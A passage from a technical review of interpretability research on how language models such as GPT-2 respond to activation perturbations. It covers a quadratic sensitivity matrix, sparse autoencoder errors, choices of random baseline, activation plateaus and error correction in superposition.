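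Their matrix K also differs from the one derived above because their perturbations can change the residual stream at every position up to the target at once. K therefore has one row for each coordinate at each of those positions, or about 1.2 million rows for a model of width 4,096 with the target at position 300. A count taken from this matrix measures something broader than the number of directions that matter at a single position.

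### Does the formula predict measured divergences?

Mudarisov and colleagues tested the formula on ten models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They added random perturbations of several sizes to intermediate activations and compared the actual change in output with the predicted change.

The linear term alone predicted changes in cross-entropy against the true token about as well as the linear and quadratic terms together, and the quadratic term alone did much worse. For KL divergence from the model's own prediction, the quadratic formula was strongly predictive at moderate step sizes. It was less reliable at the smallest steps because the changes were close to numerical noise.

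In a separate test, the steps followed the strongest eigenvectors of K instead of random directions. The predictions were best at the smallest steps and generally got worse as the steps grew. This is probably consistent with the random-direction result, because a random step in a 4,096-dimensional space moves only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction. A random step therefore has to be fairly long to have a measurable effect. Even a short step along a strong eigenvector has a measurable effect, and the formula soon stops holding as the step grows.

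The test along strong eigenvectors measures rank correlation, which shows whether larger predictions go with larger divergences but not whether the predicted sizes are right. The random test measures how much of the variation the formula explains, but the plotted averages count any score below −1 as −1, so they understate the worst failures.

Picozzi compared measured divergences with predicted ones, without fitting a scale, in 99 measurements on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi chose steps small enough to be local, so the result is more a check of the derivation and the code than a test of whether the formula holds for larger steps.

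Shafran and Geva tested longer steps, using 64 random directions and 14 step lengths from 0.3 to 128. They report that prediction and measurement agree closely across those lengths. By the same arithmetic, a random step of length 128 moves only about 2 units along any given direction in a model of width 4,096, so the result doesn't show that the formula holds for a 128-unit step along a strong eigenvector.

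### Sensitive and near-null directions

Mudarisov and colleagues next compared perturbations within the span of the top eigenvectors of K with perturbations of equal length perpendicular to it. Those within the span caused KL divergences orders of magnitude larger at almost every layer of every model they tested. The gap usually widened towards the later layers.

This has to happen for very small steps, because K was used to sort the directions. The experiment shows that the sorting still works at the step sizes they used. They conclude that a large fraction of directions are "nearly KL-neutral". This holds for a random step of the chosen length in the perpendicular space, but it does not imply that every direction in that space is harmless, or that all of them could be changed by that length at once.

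They also computed the participation ratio at each layer. It grows gradually with depth, mostly in the middle and later layers, and stays far below the model's width. They published these values only as a plot, so the trend is easier to compare with other work than the exact numbers are. Shafran and Geva found a similar rise with depth in their four models.

The paper also doesn't make clear which matrix the plotted ranks come from. The main text describes building K for each target position, while the appendix describes averaging it over examples and positions. This choice can greatly change the count, as the 100-input example shows.

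### Using K to compress a model

If K identifies directions that barely affect the prediction, a compression method should be able to discard them without making the model much worse. Mudarisov and colleagues tested this in three ways. They scored most results by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is lower for better models.

They first used the leftover-fraction rule described above to decide how much to compress each layer. A standard method approximates the network with lower-rank matrices, using the same rank in every layer. They compared the two approaches at the same overall compression. The rule helped most when the leftover fraction was 5% or 10%, and for models such as Gemma 2B, Qwen2.5 3B and OLMo-3 7B. Its advantage was smaller for some larger Llama and Gemma models. They suggest that the layers of those models have similar spectra, which would make a uniform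 rank close to the best choice.

The next experiment skipped layer updates at whole token positions instead of removing directions. It added up the part of K that belongs to each position and skipped the 5 to 30% of positions with the lowest totals. This did far less damage than skipping positions at random. It worked about as well as choosing positions by attention weight, and slightly better in several cases. It also did modestly better than using JᵀJ, which leaves out F, so weighting the logits by probability seems to help a little.

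In the last experiment, small compressed models were trained to imitate the originals, with an extra penalty on errors in sensitive directions. The results depended on which imitation loss the penalty was added to.

| Imitation loss | Comparisons improved by the penalty | Mean reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 8 of 14 | −38.4 |
| Reverse KL | 9 of 14 | 21.3 |
| Skew KL | 10 of 14 | 59.3 |

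Forward KL is the divergence from the original model's prediction to the compressed model's, and reverse KL swaps the two. Skew KL compares the original prediction with a mixture of both. With forward KL, perplexity improved in most comparisons but got worse on average.

I would not put much weight on this experiment. A fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 14 about 9% of the time. The compressed models were also very poor, with final perplexities from about 320 to 2,400. For practical reasons, the penalty passed each intermediate activation straight to the final normalisation and unembedding, ignoring the layers in between, instead of using K. The rank-allocation test is better evidence that the eigenvalues are useful, though the benefit varies between models.

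### Where the formula breaks down

The softmax alone causes problems when the logits change by more than a small amount. The table shows the effect of lowering one token's logit in a model choosing between two tokens, when that token starts with a probability of 0.5 or 0.999.

| Logit lowered by | KL from 0.5: formula | KL from 0.5: exact | KL from 0.999: formula | KL from 0.999: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
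| 1 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.012 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 4.3 | 0.050 | 3.1 |

The formula overestimates the divergence for the uncertain prediction and underestimates it for the confident one, eventually by a factor of about 60. In the confident case, the exact divergence stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply as probability shifts to the other token. This may help explain why *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* found that KL divergence followed a step-like curve even when the perturbation came right before the unembedding. The formula cannot describe activation plateaus, where the output stays flat for some distance and then changes quickly.

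The rest of the network also adds curvature. In the earlier two-token model with RMSNorm, the activation is (3, 1, 0) and the unembedding ignores the third coordinate. At that point the derivative of the normalisation factor with respect to the third coordinate is zero, so K gives this direction an eigenvalue of zero and the formula predicts no divergence at any distance. But adding 5 to the coordinate reduced the first token's probability from 0.75 to 0.64, a KL divergence of about 0.026. A direction with a zero eigenvalue therefore has no effect to second order, but moving far enough along it can still change the output.

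Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the error is guaranteed to stay below a chosen fraction of the prediction. The radius is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue considered, so including weak directions makes it tiny. In a synthetic model, their typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than this radius, depending on the model's size, but the steering direction they computed from K was still almost the same as the true best one. K may therefore be useful for choosing between directions even when it doesn't predict the size of the effect, although a synthetic model is limited evidence for that.

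Research on compression provides similar evidence. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the same expansion to changes in a model's weights and reports that the prediction becomes less accurate at the largest random perturbations. Removing a whole set of directions from an activation is usually a large change too. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses the quadratic formula for small added noise but measures the divergence directly for such removals.

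Even where the formula is accurate, the count depends on the step length the researcher chooses. In the 768-eigenvalue example, the formula puts four directions above a divergence of 0.001 for a step of 0.1, and all 768 for a step of 1. Neither length is obviously right, and both are tiny at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, where two activations from real text are about 82 units apart. Some researchers, such as Shafran and Geva, use absolute lengths. Others use a fraction of the activation's length, which can differ greatly between layers.

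Effective rank and participation ratio avoid this choice only in part. They do not change if we rescale every coordinate equally, but they do if we rescale some directions more than others. Suppose K has two eigenvalues, 100 and 1, which give a participation ratio of 1.02. If we measure distance along the first direction in units a tenth as long, its eigenvalue becomes 1 and the participation ratio becomes 2. Picozzi points out that one can build a model with identical behaviour in either set of coordinates, provided the later computation compensates. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine the count, which also depends on how we compare unit steps in different directions. The number of eigenvalues that are exactly zero is the only part of the spectrum that never depends on this comparison.

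## Which directions is GPT-2 most sensitive to?

In 2024, several researchers measured the sensitivity of small models, mostly GPT-2 small, without computing K. They moved activations in a chosen direction and compared the change in output with the change from an equally long step in a random direction. Directions taken from sparse autoencoders, or from other real activations, had stronger effects than random directions, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers drew random directions that vary as real activations do.

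### Reconstruction errors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation x with some error, the vector SAE(x) − x. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced GPT-2 small's activations with their reconstructions and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token prediction changed. As a control, Gurnee replaced each activation with a random point as far from it as the reconstruction was. On about 2 million tokens of text, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points, depending on the layer.

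Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. The first was that reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations. Changing an activation's length to match its reconstruction, while keeping its direction, caused almost no divergence. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At small displacements, changing an activation's direction raised the loss up to 42.9 times as much as changing its length, although other architectures behaved differently.

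The other explanation was that errors might build up across positions. Gurnee had replaced the activation at every token, and autoencoder errors at neighbouring tokens may be correlated, unlike random errors. But when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence at that token as the random error did.

The damage varies widely between tokens around these averages. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and others did far more. The ratio of reconstruction damage to random damage was also smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7, for autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention heads rather than on the residual stream.

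Gurnee left open the possibility that the random points were a poor comparison. Suppose that activations lie in 500 of a space's 1,000 dimensions and that the model ignores the other 500. A random step then has half its squared length in the ignored dimensions so, by the quadratic formula, it causes half as much divergence as an equally long step within the 500 dimensions that contain the activations.

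If GPT-2 responded equally to k of its 768 dimensions and not at all to the rest, and all reconstruction errors lay within those k, the same arithmetic would give a ratio of 768/k. The measured ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 correspond to k between about 170 and 350. These values are not estimates of GPT-2's effective dimensionality, because real sensitivities are unequal and the formula may fail for errors this large. But the measured gap could arise this way even if nothing were wrong with the autoencoders.

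Readers of Gurnee's post raised similar doubts about the control. One suspected that noise of equal length was not a fair comparison, and another suggested that the model discards most of a random step. Separately, *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector. This supports Gurnee's view that the errors are systematic, but does not explain why they affect the output so much.

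### Removing and doubling features

The next month, Lindsey (2024) asked in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* whether a model responds to the individual features that an autoencoder finds. Lindsey used a four-layer transformer rather than GPT-2, with an autoencoder trained on the residual stream after the third layer. For each feature, Lindsey took inputs on which it was active, either zeroed or doubled its value, and measured the average increase in the model's loss.

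The increases were larger than those from random perturbations, and Lindsey concluded that feature directions are strong "levers" on the output. But Lindsey warned that isotropic random directions, which are equally likely to point any way in the space, are arguably a weak baseline. Autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations, so their features probably lie in the more important dimensions anyway. Lindsey therefore also tried a stronger baseline, and described the results as preliminary.

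Removing a feature had a much greater effect than doubling it. Both changes move the activation the same distance, in opposite directions, so the quadratic formula predicts equal KL divergences for them. Lindsey measured the loss rather than KL divergence, and the loss can also have a linear term, so the asymmetry alone does not contradict the formula. It does suggest that removing something already in the activation may differ from adding more of it, a distinction that became important in later work.

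### Towards another real activation

In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported experiments that Heimersheim had run, with advice from Mendel, to test a prediction about superposition. Later layers may need to suppress the interference between features to stop it from growing. If so, a perturbation spread thinly over thousands of features should have little effect, and less than an equally long one concentrated on a few features.

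They perturbed activations at layer 1 in two ways. In straight mode, they added a growing multiple of a direction, until the added vector was as long as the original activation. In sphere mode, they kept the activation's length constant and rotated it towards the direction. If u is the unit vector perpendicular to x in the plane of rotation, the activation after a turn of θ degrees is

x(θ) = cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · u

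where ‖x‖ is the length of x. They turned the activation all the way to 180 degrees, where it becomes −x.

The first experiment compared the effects of turning real and artificial activations in random directions. Heimersheim drew the artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The covariance matrix records how much activations vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Turning a real activation barely changed the KL divergence until about 40 degrees, which moves the activation a distance equal to 68% of its length. With an artificial activation, the output started to change immediately. One possible explanation for the flat range around real activations is that later layers suppress small errors.

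The second experiment always started from a real activation and moved towards either another real activation, taken from unrelated text, or an artificial one. Moving towards a real activation changed the output after a shorter step or smaller turn. The angle at which the divergence passed 0.5 separated the two kinds of direction reasonably well, though the separation was less clear than it had looked in the individual curves.

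Heimersheim's explanation for this result was that the difference between two real activations might involve a couple of hundred features, while a random direction spreads its effect over many more. If so, moving along a single feature should change the output even sooner. To begin testing this, Heimersheim mixed the direction towards a real activation with two random directions and looked for the mixture GPT-2 was most sensitive to. The unmixed real direction appeared to be a local peak in sensitivity. But the test varied only two random directions in a 768-dimensional space, so mixing in other directions could still have raised the sensitivity.

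A reader of the report objected that superposition was not needed to explain these results. A random step in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given direction that later layers read, so it changes what they read only slightly. A step along one of those directions changes it much more, even in a model with fewer features than dimensions. Heimersheim replied that the results still seemed to require some form of error correction, but not necessarily the form superposition theory predicts.

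### Adding a direction without removing the original

Two months later, Lee and Heimersheim found a problem with the second experiment. A step from an activation x toward another activation y follows the direction y − x, so it adds part of y and removes part of x. A step along an autoencoder feature adds that feature but isn't designed to remove any of x.

Suppose activations x and y are perpendicular and each has length 10. A 5-unit step from x towards y removes about 3.5 units of x and adds about 3.5 units of y. If the step instead follows the difference between two other activations, both perpendicular to x, it removes nothing from x. Real activations are not all perpendicular, but the two kinds of step can still remove different amounts of x.

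Lee and Heimersheim compared five kinds of direction at layer 6, rescaling every direction to length one. The artificial activations again match the mean and covariance of real ones.

| Name | Direction | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Equally likely to point any way | No |
| Cov-random difference | Artificial activation minus the original | Yes |
| Cov-random mixture | One artificial activation minus another | No |
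| Real difference | Another real activation minus the original | Yes |
| Real mixture | One other real activation minus another | No |

Heimersheim and Mendel had already matched the covariance, so the new idea was to leave the original activation out of the direction. In a mixture, subtracting the original activation also cancels the average that all activations share.

On average, both kinds of difference changed the prediction more than the corresponding mixtures did. When the direction didn't include the original activation, real and artificial activations gave nearly the same results. Both mixtures still had a much larger effect than isotropic directions. Lee and Heimersheim ran these comparisons on about 2 million tokens and found the same pattern when they repeated them on 15 million.

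Heimersheim then added a note to the July report, saying they were less confident in the second experiment because the choice of baseline might explain most of the difference. The first experiment, on the flat range around real activations, does not depend on this comparison.

The correction explains the straight-mode result better than the sphere-mode one. Every rotation by a given angle θ leaves the same amount of the original activation, cos θ times its length, so subtracting x from the direction cannot give real activations an advantage in sphere mode. Yet Heimersheim and Mendel saw one there too, using a few short inputs at layer 1, whereas Lee and Heimersheim averaged over many inputs, mainly at layer 6. In a longer post, Lee (2024) reported that differences also had larger effects than mixtures at layer 2, but the gap was small when Lee measured the distance between activations at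 layer 11 instead of the KL divergence. Something about real activations beyond their covariance may still matter in early layers.

### Why the random baseline matters

The sensitivity matrix K shows why the two kinds of random direction give different results. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. For small steps of length α, the average KL divergence is approximately

½α² × trace(K)/d for isotropic directions

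½α² × trace(KΣ)/trace(Σ) for directions that follow the covariance

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The second formula gives more weight to directions in which activations vary more. The two averages are equal if K is the same in every direction, or if sensitivity is unrelated to variance.

Suppose activations have a variance of 9 along each of 10 perpendicular directions and 0.1 along each of another 90. A random isotropic step has, on average, 10% of its squared length in the first 10 directions, while a random step of the same length that follows the activations' covariance has about 91% there. If the model's output is equally sensitive to those 10 directions and unaffected by the other 90, the second step causes about nine times as much divergence.

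The larger effect of covariance-matched directions suggests that GPT-2 is more sensitive, on average, to directions in which its activations vary more. A particular high-variance direction may still have little effect, so the direction with the most variance is not necessarily the one GPT-2 is most sensitive to. Low-variance directions may also have a large effect, as Xu found for the smallest singular directions of the unembedding.

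Lee and Heimersheim reran Gurnee's experiment with the new baselines. Reconstructions still caused much more divergence than isotropic random points. At layer 6, they caused nearly as much as a cov-random mixture of the same length, so most of the apparent anomaly there disappears if one compares reconstruction errors with random steps that vary as activations do. At other layers, reconstructions sometimes caused more divergence than the mixture and sometimes less. Lee and Heimersheim could not explain why the match varies between layers.

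The right baseline depends on the question. Testing whether a feature direction matters more than ordinary variation in the activations requires a baseline that matches that variation. Against an isotropic baseline, a feature could seem important just because it lies in a high-variance part of the space. But isotropic directions are useful for studying how much of the whole space the model responds to, because they also sample the rarely used dimensions. A covariance-matched baseline gives those dimensions little weight, so it provides less evidence about how many of them the model is insensitive to.

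An isotropic control could also err in the other direction, because isotropic steps may disrupt predictions more by leaving the region that activations normally occupy. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of attempts to stop models from revealing personal information, addresses this possibility with an additional control. The control replaces each chosen feature direction with those of 20 other features from the same autoencoder, at the same positions and with the same step lengths. In GPT-2, isotropic steps had the weaker effect, but other models and interventions may differ.

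### Sparse autoencoder directions

Lee and Heimersheim also compared three types of autoencoder at layer 6. A local autoencoder learns to reproduce the activation. An end-to-end autoencoder learns to preserve the model's final prediction, and the third type learns to preserve both the final prediction and the activations at later layers. One might expect the last two to find the directions that affect the output most.

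For each type, they varied L0, the average number of features active per token. A lower L0 means a sparser description. They chose features that were not active in the current text and moved the activation along those features' directions.

Every set of feature directions had a larger average effect than isotropic directions. Whether a set also exceeded the cov-random mixture depended on the type and on L0. For all three types, the features of sparser autoencoders had stronger effects. Lee and Heimersheim published the KL values only as curves and bars, so the table gives only the order for three autoencoders with similar L0.

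| Autoencoder | L0 | Average KL along its feature directions |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 30.9 | Highest for short steps |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | Lowest |
| End-to-end, also preserving later activations | 31.4 | Below local for short steps, closer for long ones |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because end-to-end autoencoders preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0. Lee and Heimersheim also suspect that end-to-end features are more isotropic. If these features point partly in directions along which activations rarely vary, they should have weaker effects.

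The results for sparser autoencoders have a similar complication. Lee notes that their features may simply line up better with the leading principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. A cov-random mixture doesn't rule this out, because it matches the variance of activations as a whole, not the variance along each feature direction. Comparing each feature with random directions of the same variance would test this more directly.

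The end-to-end reconstructions also show that activations can move far in some directions with little effect on the output. They tend to be further from the original activation than local reconstructions but cause much less KL divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled the errors to other lengths, the average divergence stayed low up to about 50 units, more than half the average distance between real activations at this layer, and then rose sharply. Lee suggests that training exploits dimensions outside the usual range of activations. Because the autoencoder learned to produce reconstructions that preserve the prediction, these errors are not random and do not show that most 50-unit steps are harmless.

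The effect of sparsity on these error curves is less clear. Lee and Heimersheim say it reverses between short and long steps in the end-to-end autoencoders, but the orderings they give for the two ranges are mostly the same. They also warn that average KL hides the shape of individual curves. In individual cases, both mixtures still usually had larger effects than isotropic directions, but the pattern was less clear than in the averages.

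### Later tests of feature directions

The 2024 paper *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* tested whole activations built from autoencoder features. The model responded to these much as it did to real activations, provided they matched real ones in sparsity and in the similarity between their features. The paper concluded that a real activation is more than an arbitrary collection of features. Matching the covariance may therefore remove only part of the difference between real and artificial activations.

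*Finding features in transformers* (2026) tests a different set of candidate features, called contrastive directions. Each is the difference between the average activations for two sets of matched prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin. The control directions are differences between activations from random web text, much like Lee and Heimersheim's real mixtures. In three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, contrastive directions changed later activations after much smaller rotations than control directions did. Autoencoder features mostly behaved like the control directions.

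This is better evidence for special directions than a comparison with isotropic noise, but subtraction may still be a problem. The English-to-Mandarin direction subtracts the English average, and the researchers applied it to activations from English prompts, so it may remove something already in those activations. The random control has no particular tendency to do so.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, instead applied each direction to activations from general web text. They also changed the question. As well as measuring how strongly a model responds to one direction, they tested whether an even mixture of two directions has a weaker effect than either alone. If c₁ and c₂ are the components of a perturbation along the two directions, they model the response as a function of

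w₁|c₁|ᵖ + w₂|c₂|ᵖ

where w₁ and w₂ allow for different sensitivities. When p is 2, this is the same kind of quadratic formula as the one based on K. If the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture then reaches a given response after the same distance as either direction alone. When p is greater than 2, the mixture has to go further.

They found an average p of about 2.3 for contrastive directions across six models. Autoencoder features gave smaller values, but still above 2. Isotropic random directions and principal components gave about 2, so high variance alone doesn't seem to raise p above 2. At p = 2.3, a perturbation along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger than one along either direction alone to have the same effect. Sensitivity varies much more between directions, by up to a factor of about 70 when Ferreira da Silva and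 Heimersheim measured the response with KL divergence.

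## How far can an activation move before the output changes?

As an activation moves, a real model's output often hardly changes over some distance and then changes abruptly. The quadratic formula doesn't capture this, because under it doubling a step always quadruples the KL divergence. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* moved layer-1 activations, which are about 56 units long, in a straight line towards other real activations. On average, the final layer's activation changed fastest after about 21 units. A test with 5-unit steps might therefore class such a direction as insensitive, even though a 30-unit step would change the output a great deal.

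Researchers call the range over which the output changes little an activation plateau or a stable region. Heimersheim and Mendel first reported it in GPT-2 small, and later studies found it in most of the other models tested. There is fairly good evidence about which parts of the network produce it, but researchers agree less about why trained models have it.

### Stable regions between two prompts

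Janiak and colleagues looked for plateaus by moving from one real activation to another. They ran a model on two prompts and stored the activations A and B after the first layer, at the last token. They ran the first prompt again with A + α(B − A) in place of A, for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each value, they measured how far the residual stream after the last layer had moved from its original position and divided this by the distance at α = 1, so the resulting curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

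One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "very" replaced by "in". Qwen2 0.5B's most likely next tokens were "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. The curve was nearly flat at both ends, with a sharp jump between them. The difference between the two tokens' logits had much the same shape, so the jump was also a change in what the model predicted.

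For a pair of prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues take this as a sign that both activations lie in the same region, but the scaling makes that harder to judge because every curve ends at 1 whether the total change is large or small. They chose the three similar and three dissimilar pairs by hand, though they report that a larger analysis of prompt pairs also linked the jumps to differences in meaning. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. They suggest that more capable models distinguish more precisely even between very similar prompts.

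To compare models, they used 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts from English books and recorded each curve's maximum slope. A straight line has a slope of 1 throughout. If the whole change happened within a tenth of the path, the slope there would average 10. The median maximum slope rose with model size in both families they tested, OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion).

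Depth may be part of the reason, as well as size. OLMo 7B has 32 layers and OLMo 1B has 16, and passing through more layers can by itself sharpen a jump. The two larger Qwen2 models both have 28 layers, so comparing them shows the effect of size more clearly.

Training also sharpens the curves. They were almost straight in randomly initialised OLMo models and steepened during training, though the steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. A steeper median curve could mean that the model has more regions or that the existing boundaries are narrower. Janiak and colleagues therefore took flat slices through sets of three real activations in OLMo 7B and coloured each point by how similar its output was to the outputs of those three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. By 2.75 trillion tokens, the slices had solid patches with narrow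 borders, and in some slices a patch seemed to have split during training.

These experiments all start after the first layer. When the researchers interpolated after the seventh layer of Qwen2 1.5B instead, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later reported plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, using rotations rather than straight lines, so the Gemma exception may depend on the model version or the method.

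### Many linear pieces in one region

A network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, computes a function made of linear pieces. Within one piece, the same neurons are on and the MLP's output is a linear function of its input. Crossing into another piece switches at least one neuron on or off. Earlier researchers called these pieces polytopes and proposed them as a unit for describing what a network does.

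Stable regions seem to be much larger than that. In Qwen2 0.5B, Janiak and colleagues counted how many of the last layer's gates, which play a similar role to ReLU neurons, had different signs at the two ends of the interpolation. Hundreds or thousands did, although the output usually jumped only once. This undercounts the boundaries crossed, since it leaves out the other layers and any gate that switched and switched back.

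But the total covers the whole path, including the jump. If most gates switched at the jump, each region might contain fewer pieces than the total suggests. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found some evidence for this in GPT-2 Large. In most layers, the number of neurons that changed sign per unit of movement rose moderately at the boundary between two plateaus.

### How the layers build a plateau

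Shinkle and Heimersheim wanted to find out which parts of the network are responsible. They used pairs such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and interpolated between the two activations at the last token. A straight line between two long vectors can pass through points that are unusually short, so they rotated from one direction to the other and changed the length steadily along the way. If x is the output at some step and A and B are the outputs at the two ends, their measure is

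‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

This also runs from 0 to 1. It can miss movement that leaves the relative distances to A and B unchanged.

The plateaus formed gradually, with each later layer making the flat parts flatter and the jump steeper. Starting the interpolation later in the network made the flat parts less flat and the jump less steep, because fewer layers remained. When the number of layers between interpolation and measurement was held fixed, early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than late ones, but plateaus still appeared near the end of the network.

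Slight effects can build up across layers. Suppose each layer moves a point that is a fraction t of the way from A to B to the fraction 3t² − 2t³, which follows a gentle S-shaped curve.

| Starting fraction | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

After four layers, the point that began at 0.3 is almost indistinguishable from A, although no single layer has a sharp threshold. Shinkle and Heimersheim propose roughly this explanation, though real layers need not all follow the same curve.

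They next froze every attention block's output at its average over the interpolation, and the curves changed little. Freezing the MLP outputs instead made the plateaus disappear. In these examples, the MLPs are necessary and nearly sufficient for the plateaus.

Attention could also have produced plateaus. It turns scores into weights with a softmax, which flattens out at both ends. With two earlier tokens, a score gap of 5 gives one of them 99.3% of the weight, so widening the gap further hardly matters, while moving the gap through zero quickly shifts the weight from one token to the other. Shinkle constructed an artificial pair of activations for which a single attention operation behaves this way. The freezing experiment suggests that attention doesn't produce the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, at least for the prompts tested.

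Normalisation does not seem to be essential either. Baroni and colleagues' LayerNorm-free version of GPT-2 Large gave almost the same curves. But it was fine-tuned from an ordinary GPT-2, so its MLPs may now do some of what LayerNorm did.

The derivatives of the MLPs are consistent with this pattern. Shinkle and Heimersheim computed the Jacobian of each MLP's output with respect to its input at every step. The Jacobian's overall size was low on the plateaus and rose steeply at the boundary. The peak was narrower in later layers, partly because the early layers had pulled most of the points towards one end or the other.

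Plateaus are not perfectly flat, though. In GPT-2 small, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* found that the distance between final-layer activations grows roughly in proportion to the step size from the start, at a rate that varies between directions. For steps toward another real activation, the slope stayed within 10% of its initial value for about 12 units on average. The quadratic formula should work in this early range. A quadratic curve looks flat near zero, so a plot of KL divergence makes a plateau seem flatter than it is.

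### Plateaus around artificial activations

If a real activation were just a sum of a few features, a different sum of features should also have a plateau. The same GPT-2 study tested this with a sparse autoencoder at layer 1, building two kinds of artificial activation, each from a real one.

In the simpler kind, the researchers replaced every active feature with another that fires about as often, and gave the replacement the same strength. In the structured kind, they also tried to preserve geometry. Real activations have about 21 active features, and the strongest accounts for nearly half of the total. The researchers replaced the strongest feature with one whose cosine similarity to it was about 0.42, the average similarity between two real activations once the autoencoder's constant offset is removed. They then chose each of the other replacements to be about as similar to the new strongest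 feature as the feature it replaced had been to the original strongest feature.

The researchers used these activations as targets, moving real activations towards them. They also used them as starting points, moving them towards random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and recording how far each one could move before the final-layer activation had shifted by 20 units. Each comparison used 1,000 perturbations per type.

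| Type of activation | As a target: average distance to the steepest change | As a starting point: plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 20.6 units | Flattest |
| Structured artificial | 21.7 units | Similar to random |
| Simple artificial | 24.8 units | Steepest |
| Random, matched mean and covariance | 26.2 units | Similar to structured |

The structured activations nearly matched real ones when used as targets, but they had no more of a plateau around them than random points did. So the two tests seem to depend on different properties of real activations.

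Errors in the autoencoder do not explain the missing plateaus. When the researchers used its reconstructions of real activations as targets, the results were nearly identical to those for real activations, and the reconstructions also had plateaus. The missing plateaus must therefore be due mainly to how the researchers chose the features. Their method did not account for which features tend to occur together, and even the structured activations did not closely match the similarities between real features. The study covers only the last position at one layer of one model.

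### Error correction in superposition

The experiments on GPT-2 began with a theoretical prediction. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how a network could both store and compute with more features than it has neurons. They considered features that are either on (1) or off (0), with only a few on at once. Reading a feature from the activation gives its true value plus a small error, because the directions of different features overlap.

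These errors can grow from layer to layer. A single ReLU neuron can compute whether two features are both on by adding their readings, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. If one feature is on and the other is off, the answer should be 0. But if each reading is 0.1 too high, the neuron outputs 1.1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.2, so the error has doubled. If every layer doubled the error, an initial error of 0.1 would reach 1.6 after four layers, more than the difference of 1 between on and off.

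One remedy is a layer that pushes each reading back towards 0 or 1. For example, two ReLU neurons can turn any reading below 0.25 into 0 and any reading above 0.75 into 1, with a steep ramp in between. But that would use two neurons for every feature, which defeats the purpose of superposition. Hänni and colleagues prove that a single MLP layer of width d can return up to about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors, with their errors reduced by a large factor, provided the errors start small. At a width of 768 that would be around 21,000 features, although the theorem applies in the limit of large widths and gives no guarantee at that size.

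One proof shows that a network can carry out long calculations in superposition, on nearly all inputs with few active features, if an error-correcting layer follows each layer of computation. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) also treats accumulated errors as the obstacle that confined earlier constructions to one layer, and gives another method of removing them. These proofs show that error correction makes deep computation possible, but not that a trained transformer uses it.

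If the model corrects small errors, plateaus should follow. A random step of length 5 in a 768-dimensional space changes the reading along any particular direction by about 0.18, and a correcting layer could erase thousands of changes that small. A step of the same length along one feature changes that feature's reading by 5, which would exceed any modest threshold. Hänni and colleagues describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as "weak evidence" for such a mechanism. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute*, a workshop version of the stable-regions work, says only that the regions may contribute to error correction.

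The structured artificial activations had no plateau, which is evidence against the simplest version of this theory. If later layers clean up each feature separately, any sparse combination of true features should have a plateau, however unusual. But the autoencoder's features may not be the ones the model uses. Heimersheim and Mendel also made a narrower prediction, about real activations with a few features added or removed, whereas the later study replaced all the features.

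### A simpler explanation

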